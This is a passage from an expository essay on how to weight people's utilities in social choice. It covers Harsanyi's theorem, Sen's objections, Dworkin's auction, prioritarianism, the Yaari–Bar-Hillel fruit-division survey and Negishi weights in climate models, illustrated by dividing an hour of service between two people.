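where every weight is positive and c is a constant. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add a condition that makes the weights unique for given utility functions: each person must care about the difference between some pair of lotteries that leaves everyone else indifferent.

If each person has the same expected utility under two lotteries, the planner must value the lotteries equally. The planner's valuation therefore depends only on the list of expected utilities. A fifty-fifty mixture of two lotteries gives each person an expected utility halfway between those of the two lotteries, and the planner's valuation of the mixture must also be halfway between. A valuation with this property for every mixture must be a weighted sum of the expected utilities plus a constant.

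Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how large the weights are. Planners who weight A and B 1 to 1, 1 to 3 or 1 to 9 all meet its conditions, and any of them can describe their weights as equal by rescaling the utilities. For example, a planner who would give A 6 minutes and B 54 can measure A's utility as √x and B's as 3√y, where x and y are their minutes, and then maximise the unweighted sum. Harsanyi's case for equal weights therefore needs a separate moral argument.

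Some economists also reject the conditions. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the conditions require a planner who is indifferent between favouring A and favouring B to be indifferent between either option and a fair coin toss, although only the toss gives both a chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2004), the theorem becomes an impossibility result when people's beliefs differ, as Alice's and Bob's do about the cake.

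### Sen and Weymark's objection

Harsanyi presented the theorem as a justification of utilitarianism. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, replied that it shows only how to represent a planner's preferences. The numbers in the sum come from people's choices under risk, and showing that these numbers measure how well people fare requires a further argument.

Suppose that A's and B's wellbeing equals the number of hours they get, x and y, but both dislike risk, so their choices between lotteries imply utilities of √x and √y. A planner who adds up these utilities prefers giving each half an hour, for a total of 1.41, to giving one of them the full hour, for a total of 1. A utilitarian who adds up wellbeing would be indifferent, because every division of the hour yields the same total. If A gets 6 minutes and B gets 54, the planner with equal weights would count a small gain in A's wellbeing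 three times as much as the same gain in B's. Equal weights on utilities inferred from lottery choices can therefore amount to priority for the worse-off when wellbeing is measured in hours.

Harsanyi disagreed. He thought that if a planner uses these utility functions to represent people's interests when choosing policies, refusing to call them measures of welfare is a "camouflage operation" that hides the planner's utilitarianism. Sen held that people can judge gains and losses in welfare by introspection, without looking at anyone's choices between lotteries.

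Hilary Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is about the meaning of "well-being". A cube "twice as big" as another may or may not need a doorway twice as wide, because "twice as big" could refer to length, area or volume. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but usage did not fully settle what made one improvement twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi gave the word a more precise meaning and then proved a theorem about well-being in that sense.

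Greaves also considers other ways to fix the scale, such as counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states or measuring the brain activity that produces happiness. Neither necessarily tracks how much a change matters to someone. Harsanyi's scale has some connection to this by construction, because it is based on how good different lotteries are for a person. This is a reason to prefer his scale, but it doesn't show that earlier writers already had it in mind.

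Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen differently. They start with a utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks certain outcomes by its sum. They assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The ranking of certain outcomes can then be represented both by the sum of the welfare measures and by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If people's welfare can vary independently and some technical conditions hold, each welfare measure must itself be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Any other planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

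Greaves rejects this route because it assumes a definite measure of welfare from the start. A utilitarian could also refuse the extension to lotteries, as someone using the wellbeing scale in the example above might. But Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin also acknowledge that their weights may be unequal. Even a complete answer to Sen would therefore leave open whether A and B should be weighted 1 to 1 or 1 to 9.

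### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

One way to choose a common unit is to set each person's worst possible result to 0 and the best to 1, as in the table above. Relative utilitarianism adds up these rescaled utilities, and for A and B it selects half an hour each.

Karni and Weymark derive equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the difference in that person's chance of the best result, or in an equivalent chance. Suppose a change takes ten percentage points off A's chance of a full hour and adds ten to B's, with both otherwise getting nothing. The impartiality condition requires the planner to be indifferent to this change. The weighted loss and gain cancel only if A and B have equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale.

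*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) uses the same kind of trade to give weights a meaning without first comparing anyone's wellbeing. A planner with the weights for the 6-and-54 division would give up three percentage points of A's chance of a full hour for one point of B's. That rate stays the same whatever units the planner uses for utility. The paper proposes three axioms about such rates, which only relative utilitarianism satisfies.

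The difficulty is that the scale assumes everyone's best result matters equally. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their scale treats people as if they had the same capacity for wellbeing even when they do not, and defend this as a moral judgement. If B gets less from the service because of a disability, the disadvantage does not show up on the scale. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, if winning or losing a dollar were the best and worst that could happen to a rich person and a poor one, the scale would treat the gamble as equally important to both.

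The scale also depends on options that the planner never chooses. Suppose a new option would give B twice the utility of a full hour and leave A with nothing. B's best result has doubled, so B's utility from y hours falls to ½√y on the new scale, while A's is still √x. The planner now gives A 48 minutes and B 12, for a score of 1.12. The new option scores only 1, so the planner rejects it, but B still gets 18 minutes less than before the option was added.

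Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept some dependence of this kind. Arrow's impossibility theorem requires the planner to rank two options using only people's rankings of those two. But evidence that someone strongly prefers one of them has to come from comparing both with other options. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's requirement, mainly so that the strength of preferences can count, and show that relative utilitarianism is the only method that satisfies their axioms.

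Another problem is that income has no natural maximum. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, add that even with a maximum, the scale handles differences in risk attitudes badly. When both consume a quarter of the maximum, a person whose utility is the square root of consumption scores 0.5, while a risk-neutral person scores 0.25. The risk-averse person therefore counts as better off, although risk aversion is usually considered a burden.

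They propose choosing units so that everyone's utility rises at the same rate at the poverty line. Let c be consumption as a multiple of that line, and suppose one person's utility is ln c and another's is 2√c. Both rise at a rate of 1 at the line. At a quarter of the line the rates are 4 and 2, and at four times the line they are 0.25 and 0.5. On this scale, an extra dollar therefore does more good for anyone below the line than for anyone above it. This priority holds only for people who are averse to risk, and the method needs a defensible poverty line. The method would not restore A's factor of 3, because A's and B's utilities have the same shape.

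### Counting noticeable differences

The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice should count equally for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, revive the idea with evidence about perception. Most people can't taste a single added grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but they can taste an added spoonful. The number of noticeable steps between two options roughly measures how different they are for a person, without relying on lotteries.

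If i's utility has to rise by δᵢ before i notices, Edgeworth's weight for i is 1/δᵢ. Argenziano and Gilboa derive these weights from a condition they call Consistency, which says that when a change affects only one person's goods, society should prefer it if and only if that person does. An increase of δᵢ, or one step, is therefore the threshold for society's preference as well as for i's. Society's threshold is the same for everyone, so one person's step must count the same as another's. The formula holds exactly for allocations that differ by whole numbers of steps.

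This could give A's factor of 3 an empirical basis. If A notices 30 successive improvements between no service and a full hour and B notices only 10, giving each of these steps equal weight recovers the original scale, and A gets 54 minutes. The method therefore favors the principal with finer perception. That seems right in one of Argenziano and Gilboa's examples, in which a single parking space near an office goes to an employee who uses a wheelchair rather than to a colleague who would hardly notice the walk.

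The result seems less fair in Argenziano and Gilboa's example of a wine expert and a novice. The expert gets the excellent bottle because she notices far more difference between it and an ordinary one, but she probably learned to taste that difference by drinking good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that their model covers only one period. A model with more periods could count the novice's chance to develop a finer palate.

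Consistency also makes the moral assumption that society must ignore any change that affects only one person and is too small for that person to notice. Equating steps across people assumes that a barely noticeable improvement is equally valuable to everyone, which an experiment on perception cannot show. Scales based on answers to happiness surveys face a similar problem, because two people who both answer "7 out of 10" may not be equally happy.

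### Counting dollars

Money is the most practical unit, since people reveal what they would pay for things when they buy them. Cost-benefit analysis often adds up these amounts, but weighting each dollar equally can mean putting very unequal weights on utility.

Suppose two people each have utility equal to the natural logarithm of their wealth, and one has $90,000 while the other has $10,000. A public project would raise each person's utility by 0.01. The richer person would pay about $900 for it and the poorer person about $100. Adding up these amounts counts the richer person's gain nine times as much as the poorer person's, although the gains in utility are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that more careful versions of cost-benefit analysis correct for this by weighting people's willingness to pay.

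Argenziano and Gilboa find the same pattern in competitive markets. Under standard assumptions, a market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with each person's weight equal to the inverse of the utility they would gain from an extra dollar. Economists call these Negishi weights, and some climate models use them. If everyone has logarithmic utility and is equally sensitive to money, each person's weight is proportional to their wealth. Argenziano and Gilboa call this "one dollar one vote" and contrast it with the "one person one vote" of Edgeworth's weights.

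The inequality in this argument comes from what people owned at the start, not from the market. In an economy with only one good, nobody has any reason to trade, so every initial distribution is an equilibrium with corresponding weights. Those weights reflect initial ownership. Someone who uses dollars as the common unit of welfare also accepts that initial distribution.

### What needs no common unit

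A planner can avoid the choice of unit by multiplying utilities instead of adding them. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. If A and B would both get nothing without an agreement, the product is 3√x · √y, which is highest at half an hour each. Changing the 3 to any other positive number doesn't change this result. The planner still has to specify the fallback, and the rule ignores differences in how much each party has at stake. It leads to a fair coin toss for an indivisible prize whether the prize is worth a dollar to each party or a dollar to one and ten to the other.

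Economists who study how families divide resources face the same problem with weights. They often assume that a couple's spending is Pareto efficient and treat the weights that would select it as a measure of each member's bargaining power. A member's resource share is the fraction of the household's spending that goes on what that member consumes.

Suppose a couple spends $50,000, with $20,000 going on her consumption and $30,000 on his, and neither shares anything with the other. Her resource share is 40%. The weights depend on which utility functions the economist assumes:

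| Her utility from consumption c | His utility from consumption c | Her weight | His weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ln c | ln c | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| √c | √c | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 ln c | ln c | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With these weights, all three versions predict that she will consume 40% of the total, whatever the couple's budget. An economist therefore cannot tell which weights are right from the couple's spending, even with exact records of what each person consumes. In practice the shares are also hard to find, because surveys usually record what a household buys and not who uses it. But each person's share is a matter of fact, whichever utility functions the economist prefers.

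Lewbel (2016), in *Identifying sharing rules in collective household models*, therefore aims to estimate resource shares without "untestable cardinalization assumptions", which are assumptions about the utility scale that no data could check. Lewbel also asks how much income a woman living alone would need to be as well off as she would be if married. This question compares two situations for the same person, so it doesn't require measuring her utility and her husband's in the same unit.

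Likewise, the 6-and-54 division gives A 10% of the hour and B 90% in any unit. A designer can say that it makes them equally well off, or that it counts B nine times as much as A, only after specifying how A's utility compares with B's.

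## Which equality does equal concern require?

Suppose everyone accepts the original units, in which an hour of the service does three times as much for A as for B. A designer who wants to show A and B equal concern must still decide what to make equal.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1977) argues in *The Justification of Equality* that utilitarians, defenders of individual rights and egalitarians all try to give equal weight to each person's point of view. They disagree about what matters in each point of view and how to combine different people's points of view. Utilitarians give each person a vote in proportion to the size of her interests, and the largest total wins. Rights theorists give everyone the same limited veto over what others may do to them. Egalitarians meet the most urgent claims first, however many people have less urgent ones.

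A right against interference doesn't determine how to divide an hour that nobody owns yet. Equal concern for A and B could still mean equal weights, equal time, equal utilities or some compromise between them.

### Three equal divisions of the hour

| What is equal | Minutes (A, B) | Utilities (A, B) | Marginal utilities per hour (A, B) | Effective weights (A to B) | Budgets that would buy this division (A to B) |
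| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 54, 6 | 2.85, 0.32 | 1.58, 1.58 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Time | 30, 30 | 2.12, 0.71 | 2.12, 0.71 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| Utilities | 6, 54 | 0.95, 0.95 | 4.74, 0.53 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

If A's utility is a√x and B's is b√y, equal weights divide the hour in the ratio a² to b², equal time divides it 1 to 1, and equal utilities divide it b² to a². These ratios are all different unless a = b. If A got only 10% more utility than B from the same amount of time, the three divisions would give A about 33, 30 and 27 minutes.

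The economist Hervé Moulin identifies three leading ways to rank lists of utilities: by their sum, by their product, and by how well the worst-off person fares. For the hour, the first row of the table has the highest sum, the second has the highest product, and the third is best for the worst-off person.

The three equalities also differ in how easy they are to check. A clock is enough to check equal time. Sen points out that total utilities are observable, at least in principle, while marginal utilities concern what would happen if A or B had a little more time.

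### Equal weight for equal interests

John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". The philosopher Peter Singer calls the same idea the equal consideration of interests. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer imagines two earthquake victims and medical supplies for only one. The worse-off victim has already lost a leg and may lose a toe, while the other may lose a leg. Singer would save the leg because losing a leg is worse than losing a toe, whoever the victim is, even though this leaves the worse-off victim further behind.

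This reasoning supports giving A 54 minutes. When A and B each have half an hour, one more minute does three times as much for A as for B. Giving that minute to B would put B's smaller interest ahead of A's larger one.

Harsanyi supported the same conclusion with a thought experiment about an impartial observer, who chooses for A and B as if she had an equal chance of being either. Her expected utility is 1.58 if the weights are equal, 1.41 if the times are equal and 0.95 if the utilities are equal, so she chooses equal weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that her choice depends on her attitude to risk, and that a very cautious observer would choose something close to maximin.

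The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but did not let its participants assume they had an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that they would then choose principles that favour the worst off. Nagel asks why a choice made under those conditions should determine what is right, when other imagined choices also treat everyone as a moral equal. The same question applies to Harsanyi's observer, because whoever designs the thought experiment has already decided how to combine people's claims.

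The standard objection to equal weights is Sen's example of the disabled person who gets less income than the pleasure-wizard. Utilitarianism considers only the size of a benefit, so a rule that also gave some weight to disadvantage would already depart from it. Sen therefore does not need to assume that a disadvantaged person's claim always wins.

A utilitarian could avoid the objection by rescaling utilities until each person's marginal utility matched the moral importance of helping that person. Sen replies that few people would object to utilitarianism in this form because it has so little content. With the right scale, any efficient division of the hour would satisfy it. If utility instead measures how well people fare, A's larger gain again conflicts with B's lower position.

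### Equal utilities

The case for equal utilities begins with two modest principles. The first is that, given four utility levels, it is at least as good for two people to be at the middle two levels as at the highest and lowest. The second is that an outcome is better if it is at least as good at every position, from worst off to best off, and better at one. Leximin is the only rule that follows both principles, can rank any outcomes whatever people's utilities are, and compares two outcomes using only the utilities in them. It makes the worst-off person as well off as possible and breaks ties by looking at the next worst off. In the divided hour, leximin gives A 6 minutes and B 54.

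Sen thinks that leximin ignores too much. It ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 4 and 1, which seems reasonable, but it also ranks 3 and 2 above 10 and 1. One person's small gain can outweigh losses to a billion people who are slightly better off. Sen reports a proof that the worse-off person's priority can't be limited to choices that affect two people. Under the same background conditions, a rule that always favours the worse off in conflicts between two people must favour them against any number of people.

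Sen also doubts that utility is what should be equalised. A disabled person with a sunny temperament may be as happy as anyone else, and she would then have no claim to extra help under equal utility. Rawls's alternative measures advantage by things such as income and opportunities, but it gives her no extra help either, because it ignores how much she can do with them. Sen proposes equality of basic capabilities, such as being able to move about. If A and B were sharing an hour of transport and B used a wheelchair, this standard could give B more than half of the hour even if B were as happy as A.

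### Equal resources

In his two-part article *What Is Equality?* (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for equalising resources instead of welfare. Part of his case concerns expensive tastes. If one person needs champagne to be as happy as another is with beer, equal welfare requires giving the champagne drinker more money. As Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) summarises his view, a society treats its members as equals only if it devotes an equal share of resources to each of their lives.

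When people want different things, it is hard to say whether their shares are equal. Dworkin's test is that nobody should prefer anyone else's bundle of goods to their own. To show how a division could pass this test, he imagined an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money, which is useful only for bidding. Nobody will envy another's bundle, because anyone could have bought it for the same money. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that a market matters to this account of equality because a winning bidder must pay more for an item than others would, so the price reflects what the others give up.

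Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, give another argument for the auction. In a large population, only the auction ensures that no group envies another group of the same size. One group envies another if all its members could do better with the other group's resources.

Suppose A and B each have 50 tokens to spend on time. Tokens have no other use, so both spend all of them. At a price of 100 tokens an hour, each buys 30 minutes, and total demand equals the one hour available. An equal split is also the only way to divide the full hour without envy, because anyone with less time would prefer the other's share.

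In 1959 the mathematicians Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed how to find market outcomes of this kind by solving a maximisation problem. With equal budgets, the objective is the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities. For A and B it is

log(3√x) + log(√y) = log 3 + ½ log x + ½ log y.

With x + y = 1, the objective is highest when 1/(2x) = 1/(2y), so each gets half an hour. Since the sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of the product, the market also maximises the product of A's and B's utilities, as Nash's bargaining rule did.

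The effective weight on each principal's utility u is the slope of log u, which is 1/u. This gives 1/2.12, or 0.47, for A and 1/0.71, or 1.41, for B. The ratio is 1 to 3 because A gets three times as much utility as B from the time that one more token provides, so counting their tokens equally means counting B's utility three times as much.

The market and the product give the same split here because both principals' returns diminish in the same way. If A's utility were 3x and B's were still √y, the product would be highest with 40 minutes for A and 20 for B, but equal budgets would still buy 30 minutes each. The Eisenberg–Gale method assumes utilities that double when a buyer gets twice as much of everything. Square roots don't meet that condition, but they work here because taking logarithms turns both utilities into half the logarithm of time.

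So Dworkin's account of equal concern, one of the best known, implies unequal weights on utility, though Dworkin doesn't add up utilities and would not describe the result as counting B for more. Conversely, a market would produce the equal-weight division only if A started with nine times B's budget, which Dworkin would regard as a clear failure to treat them as equals.

Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2018), in *Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems*, describe equal weights and the weights an ordinary market implies as opposite extremes. Market weights could be just if people deserved all their initial advantages, while equal weights are easier to defend if those advantages are all a matter of luck. Dworkin's position lies between them. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a review in the *Philosophical Review*, describes his aim as a distribution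 that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People may have more because they chose to save or work harder, but not because they were born with more talent.

So it matters why B gets less from the hour. If B simply enjoys the service less, Dworkin can accept 30 minutes each. If B has a disability, the auction is not enough, because B started with less in a way that tokens do not measure. Dworkin therefore added an imaginary insurance market, in which people who do not know whether they will be disabled decide how much cover to buy. Society then compensates disabled people according to the cover people would typically have bought.

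John Roemer objected that this insurance could take resources away from disabled people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In the divided hour example, suppose two people each own half an hour and have an even chance of becoming A or B. Each maximises expected utility, which is ½ · 3√x + ½ · √y. Because A can use extra time better, they agree that whoever becomes B will hand over 24 minutes. This leaves A with 54 minutes and B with 6, which is the utilitarian division that Dworkin hoped to avoid. If the disability instead made extra time more useful to B than to A, the same insurance would give B more time. Whether it helps disabled people therefore depends on how much they gain from additional resources, which was also the problem with utilitarianism.

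### Priority for the worse off

Nagel describes a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. In the city the disabled child could get special treatment, but the family would be poorer and the neighbourhood unpleasant. In the suburbs the healthy child would thrive. Nagel assumes the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburbs than the disabled child would from the city. Moving to the city would be the egalitarian choice. Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, although other considerations could outweigh that urgency.

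Parfit used this case to introduce a different kind of view. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1991) suggests that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. This does not rest on any comparison with other people, so B's claim to help would be just as strong if A did not exist. It also differs from the familiar point that a dollar produces more utility for a poor person than for a rich one. On this view, the moral importance of utility itself diminishes as people become better off, as the abstract of *On giving priority to the worse off* (Parfit 1991) explains.

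The mathematical version adds up a value for each person, and the value rises more and more slowly as that person's utility rises. Suppose the children's utilities are as follows:

| Choice | Healthy child | Disabled child | Sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 40 | 20 | 60 | 10.80 | 6.68 |
| Suburbs | 70 | 10 | 80 | 11.53 | 6.55 |

The suburbs have the higher sum of utilities, and they still rank higher if each utility is valued at its square root. If each is valued at its logarithm instead, the disabled child gets enough priority for the city to rank higher.

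Now suppose there is a third child, healthy and in the same position as the first. The sums of logarithms become 10.37 for the city and 10.80 for the suburbs, so the same priority view now favours the suburbs. Nagel instead compares people two at a time and looks for the choice that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. A third child does not change the comparison between the other two, so helping the disabled child remains just as urgent and his method still favours the city. But Nagel doubts that a correct theory could ignore numbers completely. If many people face serious hardship and a few face somewhat worse hardship, he finds it hard to believe that the few must always come first, and he acknowledges that his method cannot explain why they need not.

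Parfit's view alone does not determine how A and B should divide the hour, because it leaves open how quickly the importance of utility falls:

| Value of a utility u | A's minutes | B's minutes | Effective weights (A to B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u (no priority) | 54 | 6 | 1 to 1 |
| √u | 40.5 | 19.5 | 1 to 2.1 |
| log u | 30 | 30 | 1 to 3 |
| −1/u | 19.5 | 40.5 | 1 to 4.3 |

Stronger priority brings the division closer to equal utilities, at 6 and 54 minutes. Each row applies a single formula to both principals, and the weights differ only because A is better off than B. If they swapped positions, the weights would swap too. Each formula would also result in full quality for the shared service, because higher utility always adds some value. The equal-utility rule left both principals with nothing in that case.

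Logarithmic priority gives the same division as Dworkin's auction, but a prioritarian chooses it because B is worse off, while Dworkin chooses it because A and B have equal claims to the hour. The two approaches give different divisions if B is better off for some reason unrelated to the service. Suppose B has a utility of 3 before getting any time. B's utility is then 3 + √y, and the sum of logarithms is highest with about 55 minutes for A and 5 for B. The auction would still give them 30 minutes each.

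### Weights that make the sum and equality agree

In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), Lloyd Shapley found a sense in which utilitarians and egalitarians can both get what they want. He considers bargainers who appeal both to efficiency, meaning the highest total utility, and to equity, meaning a fair sharing of the gains. An outcome is acceptable only if some set of scaling factors for their utilities makes it both efficient and equitable.

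With two people, the condition leads to Nash's rule. Let the scaling factors be w_A and w_B, and let u′ be a marginal utility. The scaled utilities are equal when

w_A u_A = w_B u_B,

and their sum is highest when

w_A u_A′ = w_B u_B′.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the factors and leaves u_A′/u_A = u_B′/u_B, the condition for maximizing the product of utilities. For A and B this becomes 1/(2x) = 1/(2y), so their shares must be equal.

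The factors are 1 for A and 3 for B, which turn the utilities into 3√x and 3√y. At half an hour each, both scaled utilities are 2.12 and their sum is 4.24. If either principal gets 54 minutes and the other gets 6, the sum is only 3.79.

No other weights make the two answers the same. With weights of 1 and 1, maximizing the sum gives A 54 minutes, and equalizing the utilities gives A 6. With weights of 1 and 9, maximizing the sum gives A 6 minutes, and equalizing the scaled utilities gives A 54.

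The economist Menahem Yaari developed the idea into a comparison of theories of justice in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (1981). Sen had cited an earlier version as a highly ingenious example of scaling utilities to reflect moral importance, but his general objection to scaling applies here too. The factor of 3 comes from solving the equations, not from any evidence that B gains more from the service than the original units indicate. In those units, equal time still gives a lower total than the utilitarian division and leaves B with a third of A's utility. A utilitarian or an egalitarian who takes the original units seriously therefore has no reason to accept equal time as an agreement.

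Equal time may still be an attractive compromise. The economist Rachmilevitch notes that, with two people, Nash's rule always gives each person an amount between the utilitarian and egalitarian amounts. He also proposes a midpoint between those two, where utility minus marginal utility is the same for both people. Equal time is exactly at this midpoint if time is measured in hours, because each principal's utility at half an hour then equals their marginal utility. If time is measured in minutes, marginal utilities are sixty times smaller, which moves the midpoint almost all the way to equal utilities.

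With three people, Nash's compromise can give someone more utility than either of the views it was supposed to reconcile. Suppose three people get 6, 3 and 1 units of utility from a whole pie, and proportionally less from part of it. Utilitarians give the whole pie to the first person. Equalizing utilities gives each person 0.67. Nash's rule gives each person a third of the pie, so the second person gets a utility of 1, compared with 0 under the utilitarian view and 0.67 under equal utilities.

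### How people divide fruit

Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested several of these principles on people who probably didn't know them. Between 1978 and 1980, they added a question to the end of the entrance examination at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Most of the applicants were between 18 and 23. Each had five minutes to choose the most just of several ways to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two people, Jones and Smith.

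In the basic version, Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both care only about the vitamin. If Smith gets all the avocados and 4 grapefruit, and Jones gets the rest, each of them gets 800 milligrams. The total is highest if Jones gets all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which gives Jones 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600. An auction with equal budgets would also lead to that division.

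Other versions made Smith's body less efficient, or replaced the vitamin figures with what Jones and Smith would pay for each fruit or with what they believed it contained:

| Difference between Jones and Smith | Smith's figure per fruit | Respondents | Equal benefits | Highest total | Half of each fruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs | 50 mg | 163 | 82% | 2% | 8% |
| Needs | 20 mg | 146 | 82% | 3% | 4% |
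| Needs | 9.1 mg | 52 | 38% | 12% | 17% |
| Tastes | 50 cents | 122 | 28% | 35% | 9% |
| Tastes | 20 cents | 102 | 6% | 47% | 12% |
| Beliefs | 50 mg | 145 | 51% | 7% | 34% |

When the question was about needs, most respondents rejected both the highest total and the auction's result. In the basic version, Jones loses 100 milligrams and Smith gains 50 when a grapefruit moves from Jones to Smith, so equal benefits imply that Smith's vitamins count twice as much as Jones's. When Smith gets only 20 milligrams per fruit, Smith's vitamins count five times as much, but support for equal benefits stayed at 82%. At 9.1 milligrams they count eleven times as much, and most respondents chose something else. Neither fixed weights nor a strict rule of equal benefits would produce this pattern.

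The tastes version describes Jones and Smith with the same numbers as the needs versions, but respondents were much less willing to compensate Smith. This fits Dworkin's view that people should be compensated for their disabilities but not for their tastes. The survey did not offer his insurance scheme, so the results do not show whether respondents would accept it.

Respondents were more evenly divided over beliefs. In a separate question, a man leaves $1,000 to two sons. One is convinced that the estate is worth $1,200, and the other that it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52% would give each son $500. The other 48% would give them $600 and $400, so that each received what he believed was half. The same disagreement arises over Alice and Bob's cake, where beliefs about its colour could determine who eats it.

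Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledge that an examination may have led applicants to look for a correct answer instead of a fair one. The options also listed how much of the vitamin each person would get, which may have drawn attention to equal amounts. But economists and graduate students in Israel and the United States gave almost the same answers to the basic question, and audiences at lectures responded much as the applicants did.

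One more version poses a problem for every rule that considers only utilities. Jones now needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, but his body can use it only together with another vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the avocado vitamin. Yaari and Bar-Hillel chose the figures so that the possible combinations of benefits for Jones and Smith were the same as in the basic version. A rule that maximises a weighted sum, a product or the lowest utility would therefore give them the same benefits in both versions. But only 37% of the 110 respondents chose 800 milligrams each, while 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, a split that only 2% chose in the basic version. The questionnaire mistakenly left out one of the original options, but only 8% had chosen it before, so its absence can't explain the change.

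Those who chose 1,200 and 600 may have been dividing the fruit rather than its benefits. Their choice gives Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith cannot use, and splits the avocados equally. Yet in the basic version, where grapefruit was the only fruit that both could use, nobody chose to split the grapefruit equally and give Smith the avocados.

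## What happened when climate models put a constraint into the weights?

Several well-known economic models of climate change give more weight to the welfare of richer regions than poorer ones. Their builders did this partly to stop the models from moving income between regions. But the weights also changed how much the models recommended cutting emissions, a question that a rule against transfers does not address.

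### Why the models needed a rule

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. One such model, RICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus, divides the world into 12 regions. Production in each region releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet and reduces later output, more in some regions than in others. A region can pay to cut its emissions (abatement). The model searches for the policy that maximises the sum of people's utilities over several centuries, counting later utility somewhat less.

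In RICE, utility depends on consumption, and an extra dollar adds about 2.8 times as much utility for one person as for someone twice as rich. With equal weights and nothing to prevent transfers, the best policy would therefore move income from rich regions to poor ones until consumption per person was equal everywhere.

*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) collects modellers' own accounts of this problem. In one version of RICE, regions were linked only by a channel for sharing technology. Yang and Nordhaus found that, under equal weights, capital from the richest region "inundates" this channel. Keller and colleagues wrote in 2003 that such flows would greatly improve welfare, but that without a way to block them, climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

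### Negishi's weights

The modellers took their solution from a theorem that the economist Takashi Negishi published in 1960. The theorem is the source of the market weights described earlier, which equal one divided by each person's marginal utility of income.

If person i has consumption xᵢ at the market outcome, the weight is αᵢ = 1/u′(xᵢ). The weighted marginal utility αᵢu′(xᵢ) is then 1 for everyone, so a planner has no reason to move consumption between people. The same calculation gave the weights of 1 for A and 9 for B, but used the allocation with equal utilities instead of the market outcome.

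Since marginal utility falls as consumption rises, richer people get larger weights. Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, reports that in 2025 a unit of utility in the United States, the richest region in RICE, gets about 70 times the weight of a unit in Africa, the poorest. These weights make a dollar count the same in both regions.

Negishi's procedure starts with a guess at the weights, checks how far each person is from their budget, adjusts the weights and repeats. Stanton describes the version that climate modellers use. They first run the model with no trade or transfers between regions and record each region's marginal utility in every period. They then run it again with the inverses of those marginal utilities as weights.

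Negishi's theorem gives each person a single weight for all time, but in 1996 Nordhaus and Yang let the weights vary from period to period. As they wanted, no transfer in any period could then raise the objective, and the best policy set the same carbon price in every region. A carbon price is a charge per tonne of emissions, and each region abates until cutting another tonne would cost more than the charge. With a single price, the world achieves its total abatement at the lowest cost in dollars.

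Changing the weights over time also changes how the model trades off the present against the future. A dollar in a given year has the same value in every region, including regions that expect to be much richer by then and would normally value it less. Lang cites work by Dennig and Emmerling showing that this distorts how much regions save. In a later paper with Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling found that the outcome is not Pareto efficient, although efficiency was part of the appeal of imitating a market.

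### An ethical claim or an algorithm?

Stanton reads the weights as an ethical claim that human welfare is worth more in richer regions. The models also apply diminishing marginal utility inconsistently. A dollar counts for less in a rich future than in a poorer present, but within any one year it counts the same in rich and poor regions.

Few readers of the results would know this, because technical descriptions usually state only that the weights equalise the shadow price of capital. Stanton also does not accept that redistribution is too unrealistic to model, since aid and debt relief already redistribute some income, and the abatement recommended on the basis of the same models is often beyond the reach of current technology. Stanton suggests, among other remedies, publishing results with and without the weights.

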